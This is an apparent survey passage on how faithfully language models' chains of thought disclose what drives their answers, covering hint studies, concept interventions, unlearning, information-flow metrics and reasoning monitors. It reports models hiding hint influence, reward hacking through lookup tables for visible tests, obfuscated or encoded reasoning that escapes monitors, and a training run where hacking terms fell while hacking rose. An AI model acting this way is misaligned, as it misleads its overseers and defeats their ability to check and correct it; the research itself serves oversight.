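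No text could list every influence on an answer, so tests of disclosure usually concern influences strong enough to change it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that leaving out even an influence this strong may make the reasoning incomplete rather than unfaithful.

### Biasing features

To show that a model left out an influence, a researcher has to know that the influence was there. Turpin and colleagues therefore added one themselves, a feature in the prompt that pointed to one option on reasoning questions from BIG-Bench Hard. In some prompts, the user offered an opinion about the answer. In others, the correct answer to every worked example before the question was in the same position. The versions of a question with and without the feature were otherwise identical, so a systematic shift towards the suggested option had to come from that feature.

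The models shifted toward the suggested answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), which built on this design, reports that models such as GPT-3.5 wrote reasoning that supported that answer and never mentioned the suggestion.

Such reasoning can also be false. In Reed's Wayne Rooney example, the model called shooting "from outside the eighteen" an uncommon phrase, but it commonly describes a shot from outside the penalty area, which extends 18 yards from the goal line. Someone who knows soccer could spot the error but couldn't tell from the text why the model made it.

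Turpin and colleagues also tested for social bias, using questions that ask the model to choose between two people when the facts don't settle the matter. They added weak evidence to each question, such as what each person was doing or saying. This gave the model a harmless reason to cite, and some of its explanations cited it for choices that actually depended on the person's social group.

### A score for disclosure

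In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic turned this design into a score and applied it to two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a DeepLearning.AI summary, the questions came from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The hints given to the model took six forms, from a user's polite opinion to a notice that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

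The procedure has five steps:

1. Ask the model a question without a hint and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question in a fresh context, with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep the question only if the model now gives the hinted answer.
4. Have another model (here Claude 3.5 Sonnet) judge whether the reasoning refers to the hint.
5. Divide the number of switched answers with disclosure by the number of all switched answers, and correct for switches that would have happened anyway.

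The third step matters because a model that ignored the hint has nothing to disclose. In the shop example, this step would keep only questions where the model answers B when the prompt includes the professor's opinion and something else when it doesn't.

The correction is needed because models sometimes change their answers for no visible reason. Let $n$ be the number of options, $p$ the share of questions on which the model switches to the hinted option, and $q$ the share on which it switches to some other option. The hint can't explain the switches in $q$, so they show how often chance moves an answer. They are spread over $n-2$ options, since neither the original answer nor the hinted one counts. If chance treats all options alike, it also moves about $q/(n-2)$ of the answers to the hinted option. The share of hinted switches that the hint really caused is then

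$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{q}{(n-2)\,p},$$

and the corrected score is the raw score divided by $\alpha$, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each. With the hint, it switches to the hinted option on 200 of them and to another option on 40. Chance accounts for about 20 of the 200 switches, so $\alpha$ is 0.9. If the reasoning discloses the hint in 45 of the 200 cases, the raw score is 22.5 percent and the corrected score is 25 percent.

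The assumption that a random change of answer is equally likely to land on any other option is weakest when the hint is correct. A model that first got a question wrong may get it right on a second attempt without using the hint, and the correction for chance would still count many of those cases as undisclosed use of the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it appeared to have used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 percent. In most of these cases, a reader of the reasoning would not have learned about something that changed the answer.

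*Reasoning for No Reason* points out that the task was easier than many real ones, because a model with a hint could copy it without reasoning. The low scores might therefore be limited to questions of this kind. Bürger and colleagues' thyroid cases suggest that they aren't, since the model left out influences there even though it needed the text to reach its diagnosis.

### Are reasoning models better at disclosure?

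A few months earlier, Chua and Evans had compared models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length with models of the older type, which also write a chain of thought when asked. They used MMLU questions and seven kinds of hint. Under their judge's strict rule, the text had to suggest that the model would have chosen differently without the hint, and repeating the hint was not enough.

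The table shows how often each model disclosed four of the hints, among answers that had switched.

| Hint | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best older-type model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside the right answer in the examples, and beside one option in the question | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
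| An earlier answer inserted under the model's own name | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The closest comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model. R1 disclosed the professor's opinion 59 percent of the time and V3 only 7 percent. But when the hint was a user asking "Are you sure?" after the model's first answer, no model disclosed it more than occasionally.

Long reasoning could raise these rates simply because a model that mentions everything in the prompt will mention the hint, whether or not it used it. Chua and Evans therefore also measured precision, the share of apparent disclosures that came with a real switch, and combined it with the disclosure rate. The reasoning models still did better than the older ones. They also did better than a model that disclosed hints at random would, except on the inserted answer and "Are you sure?".

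Chua and Evans suggest that the difference comes from training. Developers train older models partly with a reward model, which scores whole responses by how much people would like them. R1's training mostly rewarded correct final answers, whatever the reasoning. To see whether reward models might discourage disclosure, Chua and Evans collected pairs of responses that gave the same answer, one with disclosure and one without, and had GPT-4o score them for following instructions. Excluding ties, GPT-4o preferred the response without disclosure in 63 to 71 percent of pairs, depending on the model that wrote them. This evidence is indirect, because GPT-4o stood in for the reward models that developers use.

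Chua and Evans also asked the older models to include all relevant factors in their reasoning. This made no significant difference, so unclear instructions alone do not explain the omissions.

The comparison between the two types of model is more reliable than any single rate, because rewording the judge's instructions changed the rates in a similar way for all models. R1's rate ranged from near zero to 59 percent depending on the hint, so no single figure describes how often it discloses what influenced it.

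### Twelve open-weight models

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA, once without a hint and once with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. One of the six hints reordered the options, which is hard to assess from the text. The other five changed 10,276 answers to the hinted option, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint or only mentioned it.

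| Hint | Switched answers | Share with disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

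Models disclosed hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that involved social pressure. Young had expected the opposite for the grader hint, and suggests that safety training may encourage models to point out ethical violations.

Chance switches probably exaggerate the difference. Young attributed every switch to the hinted option to the hint, without Chen and colleagues' correction. Each hint appeared in 5,976 runs. If 2 percent of those answers switched to the hinted option by chance, they would make up about 18 percent of the switches under the earlier-conversation hint but less than 4 percent under the unauthorised-access hint. Correcting for this would raise the lowest rate in the table to about 43 percent, still far below the highest.

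The models' rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported for it. Young attributes this to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a different judge. Young's second automatic method gave rates 13 points higher on average, so the measured rate depends on the choice of judge.

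Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often hidden from the user, before a visible answer that may contain a short explanation. Young then searched both for keywords that suggest a mention of the hint, such as "professor" and "grader". On average, about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought contained such a word, compared with about 28.6 percent of the visible answers.

| Model | Keyword in hidden reasoning | Keyword in visible answer |
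|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |

Young describes this as models suppressing in their answers what they acknowledge in their reasoning. The figures don't establish suppression, because a visible answer is often only a few lines long and leaves out most of the reasoning, including parts unrelated to the hint. They do show that people who read only the answer will miss most of these influences. A low rate of disclosure in visible answers therefore can't be used as evidence about the chain of thought.

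A keyword is also much weaker evidence than disclosure. Qwen3.5-27B's hidden reasoning contained a keyword in 99.3 percent of cases, but the judge found that the reasoning depended on the hint in only 68.3 percent. In many of the other cases, the model presumably wrote about the hint without acknowledging that it had followed it.

### Contradictory answers to reversed questions

All of these results concern hints that researchers planted, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, which few users mention to a model. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for undisclosed influences in ordinary questions. They asked models whether one thing was larger, later or further south than another, then asked again with the two things swapped. One answer has to be yes and the other no, so a model that answers no to both, with a plausible argument each time, can't be applying one consistent line of reasoning.

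Gemini 2.5 Flash gave inconsistent answers about the relative positions of the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and answered no. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrote that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents, and again answered no. Over 200 runs of each question, it answered no to the first 99 percent of the time and to the second 63 percent of the time. It did not mention a leaning towards no in either argument.

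An occasional contradiction could be a slip, so Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, over ten runs of each.
- Its answers to the whole group of similar questions, such as all those comparing the lengths of books, leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The version it got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

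GPT-4o-mini met these conditions on 13.49 percent of the 4,834 pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42 percent and DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small budget for extended thinking met them on two pairs, or 0.04 percent.

These rates are much lower than the omission rates in hint studies, but the two can't be compared directly because hint studies divide by the answers that the hint changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues divide by all pairs of questions, most of which the model answered consistently. The lowest rates are also hard to distinguish from zero. The researchers estimate that about 2 percent of their pairs remain ambiguous, and a few ambiguous pairs could produce all the contradictions found in the best models.

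Another possible explanation for the contradictions is that the order of the names affects which facts the model recalls, and the model then reasons honestly from those facts. In many pairs the model did give different facts, such as two release dates for the same film. Arcuschin and colleagues found that in a median of 52 percent of the contradictory pairs, across eight models, the facts changed but the type of argument didn't. In a median of 18 percent, the argument changed while the facts stayed the same, as in the river example, and recall can't explain those.

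They also report that the leaning towards yes or no was partly detectable in a model's internal states before it began to reason. This supports the idea that the leaning came first and shaped the argument, though they don't claim to have established the direction of causation. For the pairs in which only the facts changed, faulty recall is still a possible explanation.

The same paper includes a second test without hints, on problems from the Putnam, a very difficult university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which $n$ there are positive whole numbers with $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single set of numbers for $n = 2$, which failed, and wrote that after careful examination there were no solutions for any $n$ of 2 or more. Its final answer, $n = 1$, was correct. The text claims a careful examination but doesn't contain one. The bad inference alone would not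 make the text unfaithful, because the model may really have reached its answer that way. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a separate conversation, it recognised the step as invalid.

### Changing one concept at a time

Reversing a question can reveal a leaning towards yes or no, but it can't show which parts of a more complicated question affected the answer. The nursing example comes from a method Matton and colleagues designed to identify those parts. A second model lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, genders and skills, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The researchers then compare two quantities for each concept.

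The first is its *causal effect*, or how much changing it alters the model's answers. If $P(Y \mid x)$ gives the probabilities of the possible answers to question $x$, and $x'$ is the question with concept $C$ changed, the effect is

$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \text{average over } x' \text{ of } D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x') \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The second quantity, the *explanation-implied effect* or EE, is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two quantities across all the concepts in a question, and it is high if the explanations mostly cite the concepts that affect the answer.

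In one question, two men were volunteering at a bake sale. A rich man was checking the oven, and a low-income man was asking for help with measurements. The models could choose either man as the one who was generally incompetent, or answer that this was undetermined.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
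| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| How wealthy each man was | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | | −0.34 | |

GPT-4o always cited what the men were doing, which had almost no effect on its answer, and never cited their wealth, which had a large effect. A hint test checks only for the second kind of failure, where the model omits something that influenced its answer. This method also finds stated reasons that don't appear to have affected the answer, so it comes closer to testing the whole content-level claim.

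In this case, both GPT models almost always answered "undetermined" and usually explained that the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the references to the men's wealth, leaving the question just as ambiguous, both models frequently chose the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues conclude that safety training had taught the models to avoid such judgments when a question mentions social groups, and that the explanations left this out. The undisclosed influence was therefore not a prejudice against the poor, and such influences can evidently be harmless or even desirable.

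GPT-3.5 received a high score of 0.72 even though its explanations almost never mentioned wealth, which had a considerable effect. The score was high because the explanations correctly cited the most influential concept and left out the least influential. An average of this kind can hide a single omission, which may be what a reader most needs to know about. Matton and colleagues similarly note that GPT-3.5 had the highest overall score on the social-bias questions (0.75, against 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o), but its omissions more often concealed bias. With only 30 questions, the margins of error were too wide to rank the three models with confidence.

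Scores on questions from medical licensing exams were lower, between 0.30 and 0.50. One question was about a young woman with signs of an eating disorder who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choice of treatment more than any other concept did, but the model's explanations never mentioned it and always cited her vital signs, which had much less effect.

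The method works best when concepts can vary independently. If a question gives the same information in two ways, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged because the other remains, so both will seem unimportant. Matton and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest changing several concepts at once.

### Unlearning a reasoning step

Another method changes the model instead of the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) object that deleting a sentence from the reasoning doesn't delete the information from the model's parameters. In the shop example, a researcher could cut the sentence about customers reacting slowly to higher prices, but the model might still use that information to answer B. The unchanged answer would make the sentence look irrelevant.

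Tutek and colleagues therefore try to remove the information from the model itself. They split a chain of thought into sentences. For each sentence, they use negative preference optimization to adjust some of the model's parameters so that it is less likely to write that sentence's nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers. They then have the altered model answer the original question without writing any reasoning. If unlearning any one of the sentences changes the answer, they count the whole chain as faithful.

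Altering a model might also change its answers by damaging it more generally, so they checked for this. The altered models gave the same answers as before to at least 94 percent of other questions from the same set, and their MMLU scores hardly changed. When the altered models wrote out their reasoning, it usually supported a different answer, which suggests that the alteration affected more than a few words.

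The table gives, for two sets of questions, the share of chains for which unlearning a sentence changed the answer and the share for which inserting a mistake into the text changed it.

| Model | ARC Challenge: unlearning | ARC Challenge: mistake | StrategyQA: unlearning | StrategyQA: mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 40% | 16% | 31% | 32% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | 31% | 71% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 32% | 48% | 30% |
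| Phi-3-mini | 39% | 28% | 22% | 50% |

Unlearning changed more answers than text interventions did in most comparisons, and Tutek and colleagues conclude that text interventions may underestimate faithfulness. They also treat their own figures as a lower bound, because an unchanged answer may mean that the reasoning was unfaithful, that the unlearning failed, or that the model had another way to reach the same answer.

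A changed answer is not quite conclusive either. Some sentences in a chain of thought state the answer. Training a model to avoid such a sentence could push it away from that answer even if the sentence played no part in reaching it, and the checks on other questions would not reveal this.

Tutek and colleagues use unlearning to test whether a model relies on the information in a reasoning sentence, which is part of the content-level claim. As in a text intervention, the researcher disturbs something and watches the answer. But the altered model writes no reasoning before it answers, so the test can't support a token-level claim that the text affected the answer. The study uses only questions that the model answers the same way with and without reasoning, and for these questions a researcher using a truncation test would classify the reasoning as post-hoc.

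Unlearning tests only part of faithfulness because it can target only what the model wrote. If the shop model stopped answering B after unlearning the sentence about slow reactions to higher prices, that would be evidence that this consideration influenced its answer. But the test, like deleting the text, would not show that the reasoning had left out the professor's opinion.

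## The views that ask for both properties, or only for usefulness

Some researchers accept a chain of thought as an explanation only if the answer depends on it and it discloses what influenced the answer. Others think it matters in practice whether people learn something useful from reading the text, so neither property is quite the right standard.

### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

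Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take the stricter view in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought and found that 21.7 percent based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the reasoning describes what the model computed. Among the 35 papers on medical AI, 40 percent did. An earlier version, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), put the overall figure at 24.4 percent.

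Barez and colleagues don't expect the text to mention everything the model computes. They call an explanation faithful if it is a correct *causal abstraction*, a simplified account that includes every important cause and describes correctly how those causes relate. They break this down into four conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each step matters to the answer. A step fails if the model would give the same answer after someone replaced it with its opposite. | Token-level |
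| Causal dependence | The answer results from the stated reasoning, and the reasoning is not a justification added to a choice made on other grounds. | Token-level as worded, content-level in their example |
| Completeness | The text discloses all the critical causes of the answer. | Content-level |
| Soundness | The steps meet the usual standards of good reasoning, such as logic or the law. | Neither |

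One example given of a failure of causal dependence concerns a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. A model works out that the third side is 13 cm and adds the three to get a perimeter of 30 cm. Then someone adds the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the prompt. The model copies it into its last step and answers 32 cm, without mentioning where the figure came from. But the answer may well depend on that written step. If a researcher changed the 32 in that step to 30, the model might answer 30. The fault is that the text presents a copied number as the result of an addition, and a text intervention would not reveal that.

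Barez and colleagues write that soundness is not strictly necessary for faithfulness, since a model can reason badly, but they then describe all four of their conditions, including soundness, as jointly necessary. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, an accurate record of a bad argument is faithful. Requiring soundness makes sense if people will base decisions on the explanation, but an unsound step is not evidence that the model left anything out.

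Barez and colleagues recommend testing with both hints and edits, but acknowledge that each has limits. A high rate of disclosure shows nothing about the steps that don't concern the hint. An edited chain may be one the model would never have written, so a changed answer might reflect the strangeness of the text rather than the importance of the step. They therefore also want researchers to find the activity inside the model that corresponds to each written step, disturb it and see whether the answer changes. The more detailed methods require too much computation for large models, and the less demanding ones give only coarse or correlational results. Even a perfect version would confirm only that the written steps affected the answer, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning that passed could still be incomplete.

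### Faithfulness as a flow of information

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley also require several properties at once, but they define them mathematically, so researchers don't have to design a new hint or edit for every task. Let $P$ be the prompt, $C$ the chain of thought and $A$ the answer.

- *Sufficiency* means that the reasoning pins down the answer, so $H(A \mid C)$ is low. The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty. It is zero if the reasoning leaves only one possible answer and one bit if it leaves two equally likely ones.
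- *Completeness* means that the prompt adds almost nothing once the reasoning is known, so $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$. The conditional mutual information $I(P; A \mid C)$ equals $H(A \mid C) - H(A \mid P, C)$, the amount by which seeing the prompt as well reduces the uncertainty.
- *Necessity* means that changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Completeness in this sense is the chain "question → reasoning → answer" written as a formula.

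To estimate sufficiency, Jia and colleagues have a separate model predict the answer from the reasoning. For the other two properties they use attention masks. One mask stops the answer tokens from attending to the prompt, which gives an estimate of $p(A \mid C)$. Another stops them from attending to the reasoning, which gives $p(A \mid P)$. Jia and colleagues then compare each result with the model's normal behaviour:

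$$\text{KL-DE} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C) \,\|\, p(A \mid C)\big)$$

$$\text{KL-Nec} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C) \,\|\, p(A \mid P)\big)$$

KL-DE measures the direct effect of the prompt, so it should be low when the chain of thought is complete. When the chain of thought is necessary, KL-Nec should be high, because it measures what is lost without the reasoning.

They prefer a second pair of measures, because KL-DE becomes unstable when a model is almost certain of its answer. For each token $t$ they compute $g_t$, the sensitivity of the answer to a tiny change in the numbers that represent that token. They then calculate what share of the total sensitivity falls on the prompt and what share on the reasoning:

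$$\text{Grad-DE} = \frac{\sum_{t \in P} g_t}{\sum_{t} g_t}, \qquad \text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{\sum_{t \in C} g_t}{\sum_{t} g_t}$$

Grad-DE and Grad-Nec are shares of the same total, and the answer's tokens make up the rest. If the answer's share stays constant, any fall in Grad-DE means an equal rise in Grad-Nec. Jia and colleagues argue that completeness and necessity are logically independent, but these measures can hardly give independent evidence about them.

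### Reasoning that carries a hint without naming it

In the shop example, a professor's hint might lead the model to write an argument about the February price rise, and the argument might then be the only thing that leads it to answer B. The probabilities could look like this:

| What the answer tokens can attend to | A: road works | B: price rise | C: bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reasoning | 5% | 90% | 5% |
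| Reasoning only | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Prompt only | 45% | 10% | 45% |

The first two rows are identical, so KL-DE is zero and the reasoning counts as complete. The first and third rows are very different, with a KL-Nec of about 1.76 (using natural logarithms), so the reasoning counts as necessary. If the separate model assigns the same probabilities when given the argument, the remaining uncertainty is 0.57 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for three equally likely options, so sufficiency is fairly good. The text would pass all three tests even though it never mentions the professor.

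Jia and colleagues describe completeness as if it would catch such a case. Their example of a failure is a hint that changes the answer while the reasoning stays nearly the same and doesn't mention the hint. That hint must have bypassed the text to reach the answer, and it also goes unmentioned. But a hint can go unmentioned without bypassing the text if it changes the reasoning too, as the user's suggestion did in Reed's Wayne Rooney example.

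The two papers therefore use "completeness" for different properties. Barez and colleagues use it for disclosure, a content-level property, while Jia and colleagues use it for the absence of a direct route from prompt to answer, a token-level property. The shop model's reasoning has the second property but not the first, and Bürger and colleagues' thyroid diagnoses came close to the same combination.

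The mask is also lenient because, although it stops the answer from attending to the prompt, the answer can still draw on internal states from the reasoning, which the model computed while attending to the prompt.

### Does a better flow of information bring more disclosure?

To check their measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on GPQA questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four other models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. By this standard, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the influence in 89.4 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3 percent. The entropy and gradient measures also ranked Qwen higher, but KL-Nec ranked DeepSeek higher, and Jia and colleagues concluded that KL-Nec was biased.

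Another explanation is that KL-Nec was right. A model can usually follow a hint without writing anything, as Bürger and colleagues found on ordinary multiple-choice questions, and it can still acknowledge the hint if it does write. Qwen may have both disclosed more and depended less on its text. Treating the result as an error assumes that disclosure and dependence on the text go together, which the comparison would have to establish. With only two models, a measure also has an even chance of ordering them as expected by luck.

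The training experiments are better evidence of a connection. Jia and colleagues changed how reinforcement learning updates a model to weaken the direct route from prompt to answer. In CoT Gradient, the most consistent of their four methods, only token positions in the reasoning contribute directly to parameter changes. They left the rewards unchanged and did not reward the model for mentioning a hint.

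In one experiment, a small Gemma model was trained on arithmetic problems that came with guesses from a "Stanford professor", 75 percent of which were right. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses, but its reasoning seldom contained the guessed number. All four new methods made the number appear there much more often. Jia and colleagues then altered the number in either the prompt or the reasoning. Altering it in the prompt had more effect on the answer after ordinary training, but altering it in the reasoning had a similar or larger effect after most of the new methods.

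In another experiment, models repaired faulty programs and were rewarded for passing a set of visible tests. They learned to write a lookup table of the right outputs for those tests, which fails on anything else. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32 percent of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, its reasoning described general debugging and almost never showed the table. Three of the four methods made the table appear in the reasoning much more often, although the model still cheated.

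The effect also carried over to hints that were absent from training. Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics without hints, then gave it wrong hints. Training with CoT Gradient didn't make the model follow these hints less often. But among the answers that did follow the hint, the share that mentioned it at least implicitly rose to about 90 percent with CoT Gradient and fell with ordinary training.

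These results suggest that a model which can't easily learn to take information straight from the prompt will write down more of the information it needs, which is not always the information a reader needs. A lookup table in the reasoning reveals the cheating, but the professor's number does not, because the model could present it as its own calculation, like the 32 cm in the triangle. The arithmetic experiment would still count that as a mention.

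### Reading the reasoning compared with other ways of interpreting a model

Nostalgebraist's essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* instead compares reading the chain of thought with other methods for understanding a model, and concludes that it does very well.

One of those methods is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal state down into many "features". Ideally each feature stands for something recognisable, but a researcher often has to look through many examples to guess what it is. A related tool, the transcoder, replaces part of the network with a more readable version that does approximately the same computation, though both tools lose some accuracy.

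Nostalgebraist asks the reader to imagine a transcoder that produces a plain English sentence describing what its part of the network is doing. The sentence nearly always makes sense and fits what the model does next, and using the transcoder does not reduce accuracy. Researchers would treat this as a breakthrough. Yet a chain of thought already has these advantages for the part of a model's work that takes many steps in sequence, because the results of each step have to pass through the text.

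The analogy covers the drawbacks too. Editing the imaginary transcoder's sentence might not change the model's output, since a later part of the network could compensate for the edit. Researchers already see this with existing methods and call it self-repair. They find it a nuisance, but they don't conclude that their features are deceptive.

This is a good response to people who dismiss the reasoning because a text intervention left the answer unchanged, but it is less effective against the hint studies. Self-repair makes it hard to tell whether a description matters, whereas a description that regularly omits the candidates' gender will mislead readers about the same thing every time. Nostalgebraist replies that human explanations leave things out too, and people don't usually consider them worthless for that.

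Barez and colleagues think models should meet a higher standard than people, for three reasons. First, in critical fields, what a person says can be checked against other evidence, such as official documents, while papers often present a chain of thought with no such check. Second, training can teach a model to keep its aims out of its reasoning, even if nobody intends this. Third, it is acceptable to inspect a model's internal states in ways that would be unacceptable with a person. The first two reasons justify caution in any use of the text. The third shows only that a stricter check is permissible, and Barez and colleagues say that such a check is not yet practical for large models.

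Nostalgebraist and Barez and colleagues disagree less than their titles suggest. Nostalgebraist accepts that the reasoning leaves things out and sometimes "lies", and Barez and colleagues want people to keep using it for communication and monitoring. They differ mainly over what to assume when nobody has checked the reasoning. An explanation based on textbook medicine may be useful to a doctor even if the model copied its diagnosis from a similar case, because it gives the doctor something to verify. Barez and colleagues reply that the explanation may also hide a systematic error that only someone who knew how the model reached its diagnosis would notice.

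### Monitorability

Monitorability is how well a reader of the reasoning can detect or predict some behaviour of interest. The reader is often another model, because there is too much text for people to read. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) make the case for preferring this standard to faithfulness. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut its developers did not intend, such as the lookup tables above.

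Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for reward hacking by an advanced reasoning model while it was being trained on programming tasks. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs. The model often stated openly in its reasoning how it planned to get round the task. Baker and colleagues leave open whether the reasoning was complete, since a monitor needs only enough information to recognise the target behaviour.

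METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, applied this standard to a test that resembles the hint studies. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) accepts that people should not take everything in the reasoning at face value, but argues that it can still be useful for monitoring. METR gave models questions that they could not feasibly answer without a clue, and had an automated monitor read the reasoning for signs that they had used one. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), when a model needed a chain of thought to use the clue, the text almost always contained enough information for the monitor to tell that the model had used it.

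Requiring only usefulness is less strict than requiring disclosure. A model might work through a clue step by step without writing that the clue determined its answer. This would not count as disclosure under Chua and Evans' strict rule, but the monitor could still succeed.

METR's finding also fits a LessWrong commenter's objection to Chen and colleagues' hint study, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. Following a simple hint takes so little computation that a model can do it while producing a single token. The dangerous behaviour that worries safety researchers would often take a long series of steps, such as working out a plan and its consequences, and the model would have to do much of that in writing. If so, low disclosure of simple hints is weak evidence about whether a monitor would notice a complicated plan.

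In Bürger and colleagues' thyroid cases, the model's written reasoning was necessary but left out real influences. This is compatible with METR's findings because the writing was needed for different things. In METR's test, the model needed it to work out the clue. In the thyroid cases, the model needed it to reach a diagnosis, but may have needed hardly any for the patient's sex to influence that diagnosis. A monitor has the best chance of detecting an influence when the model needs written reasoning to use that influence, not just to complete the task as a whole.

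METR has also used reasoning to assess real models. Before GPT-5 was released, an automated review of its reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Text that explicitly describes cheating is useful evidence even if other parts of the reasoning are incomplete. The absence of such text is weaker evidence, and depends on having some reason to think that the behaviour would have left a trace.

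### Three kinds of unfaithful reasoning

If the aim is to monitor models, some kinds of unfaithfulness matter more than others. Max Nadeau distinguishes three:

| Kind | What happens | Lanham and colleagues' relevant edit |
|---|---|---|
| Epiphenomenal reasoning | Writing the text doesn't help the model to reach its answer. | Truncation |
| Hidden parallel reasoning | The model uses the extra tokens to compute, but doesn't write down the intermediate results. | Filler |
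| Encoded serial reasoning, or steganography | The model passes results from one step to the next in a form that a typical reader can't understand. | Paraphrase |

To call reasoning epiphenomenal is to make the token-level claim that the text made no difference. Such reasoning can be harmless if the text is accurate. In hidden parallel or encoded reasoning, the text does make a difference, but its stated content doesn't describe the reasoning the model did.

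Nadeau considers encoded reasoning the most dangerous kind, since it would let a model carry out long chains of thought, or exchange messages with other models, without human oversight. The other two kinds allow only comparatively short and simple hidden reasoning. This ranking is sensible for someone looking for elaborate plans but would be a poor one for an employer, because the preference for women in Matton and colleagues' nursing example probably needed no plan.

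That example also doesn't fit neatly into any of the three. The written argument may have helped produce the choice, and it need not have contained a code or stood in for a long hidden calculation, but it left out the candidates' gender. Hint studies detect omissions like this whether or not the text affected the answer, so their results can't be attributed to epiphenomenal reasoning alone.

A broader objection to judging reasoning only by whether it lets a reader predict what a model will do is that a text can make an action easy to predict and still hide the reason for it. Someone who read half of GPT-3.5's explanation in the nursing example could probably guess which candidate it was about to choose, but would wrongly predict its choice when the genders were swapped. The reason matters partly because it determines what the model does in other situations.

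Defenders of monitorability can reply that the monitor was checking for the wrong property. Reasoning is monitorable for particular properties, and a monitor can use this text to predict which candidate the model will choose, but not to tell whether gender affects the choice. The reply is correct, but it makes the standard less simple. A developer has to know in advance which properties matter, and for some of them, including hidden motives, a monitor needs much the same information that the disclosure view requires.

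### An accidental penalty at Google

Training can change how much a model's reasoning reveals. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not used for any model Google released.

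| Change over the course of training | |
|---|---|
| Frequency of hacking-related terms in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | up 26% |
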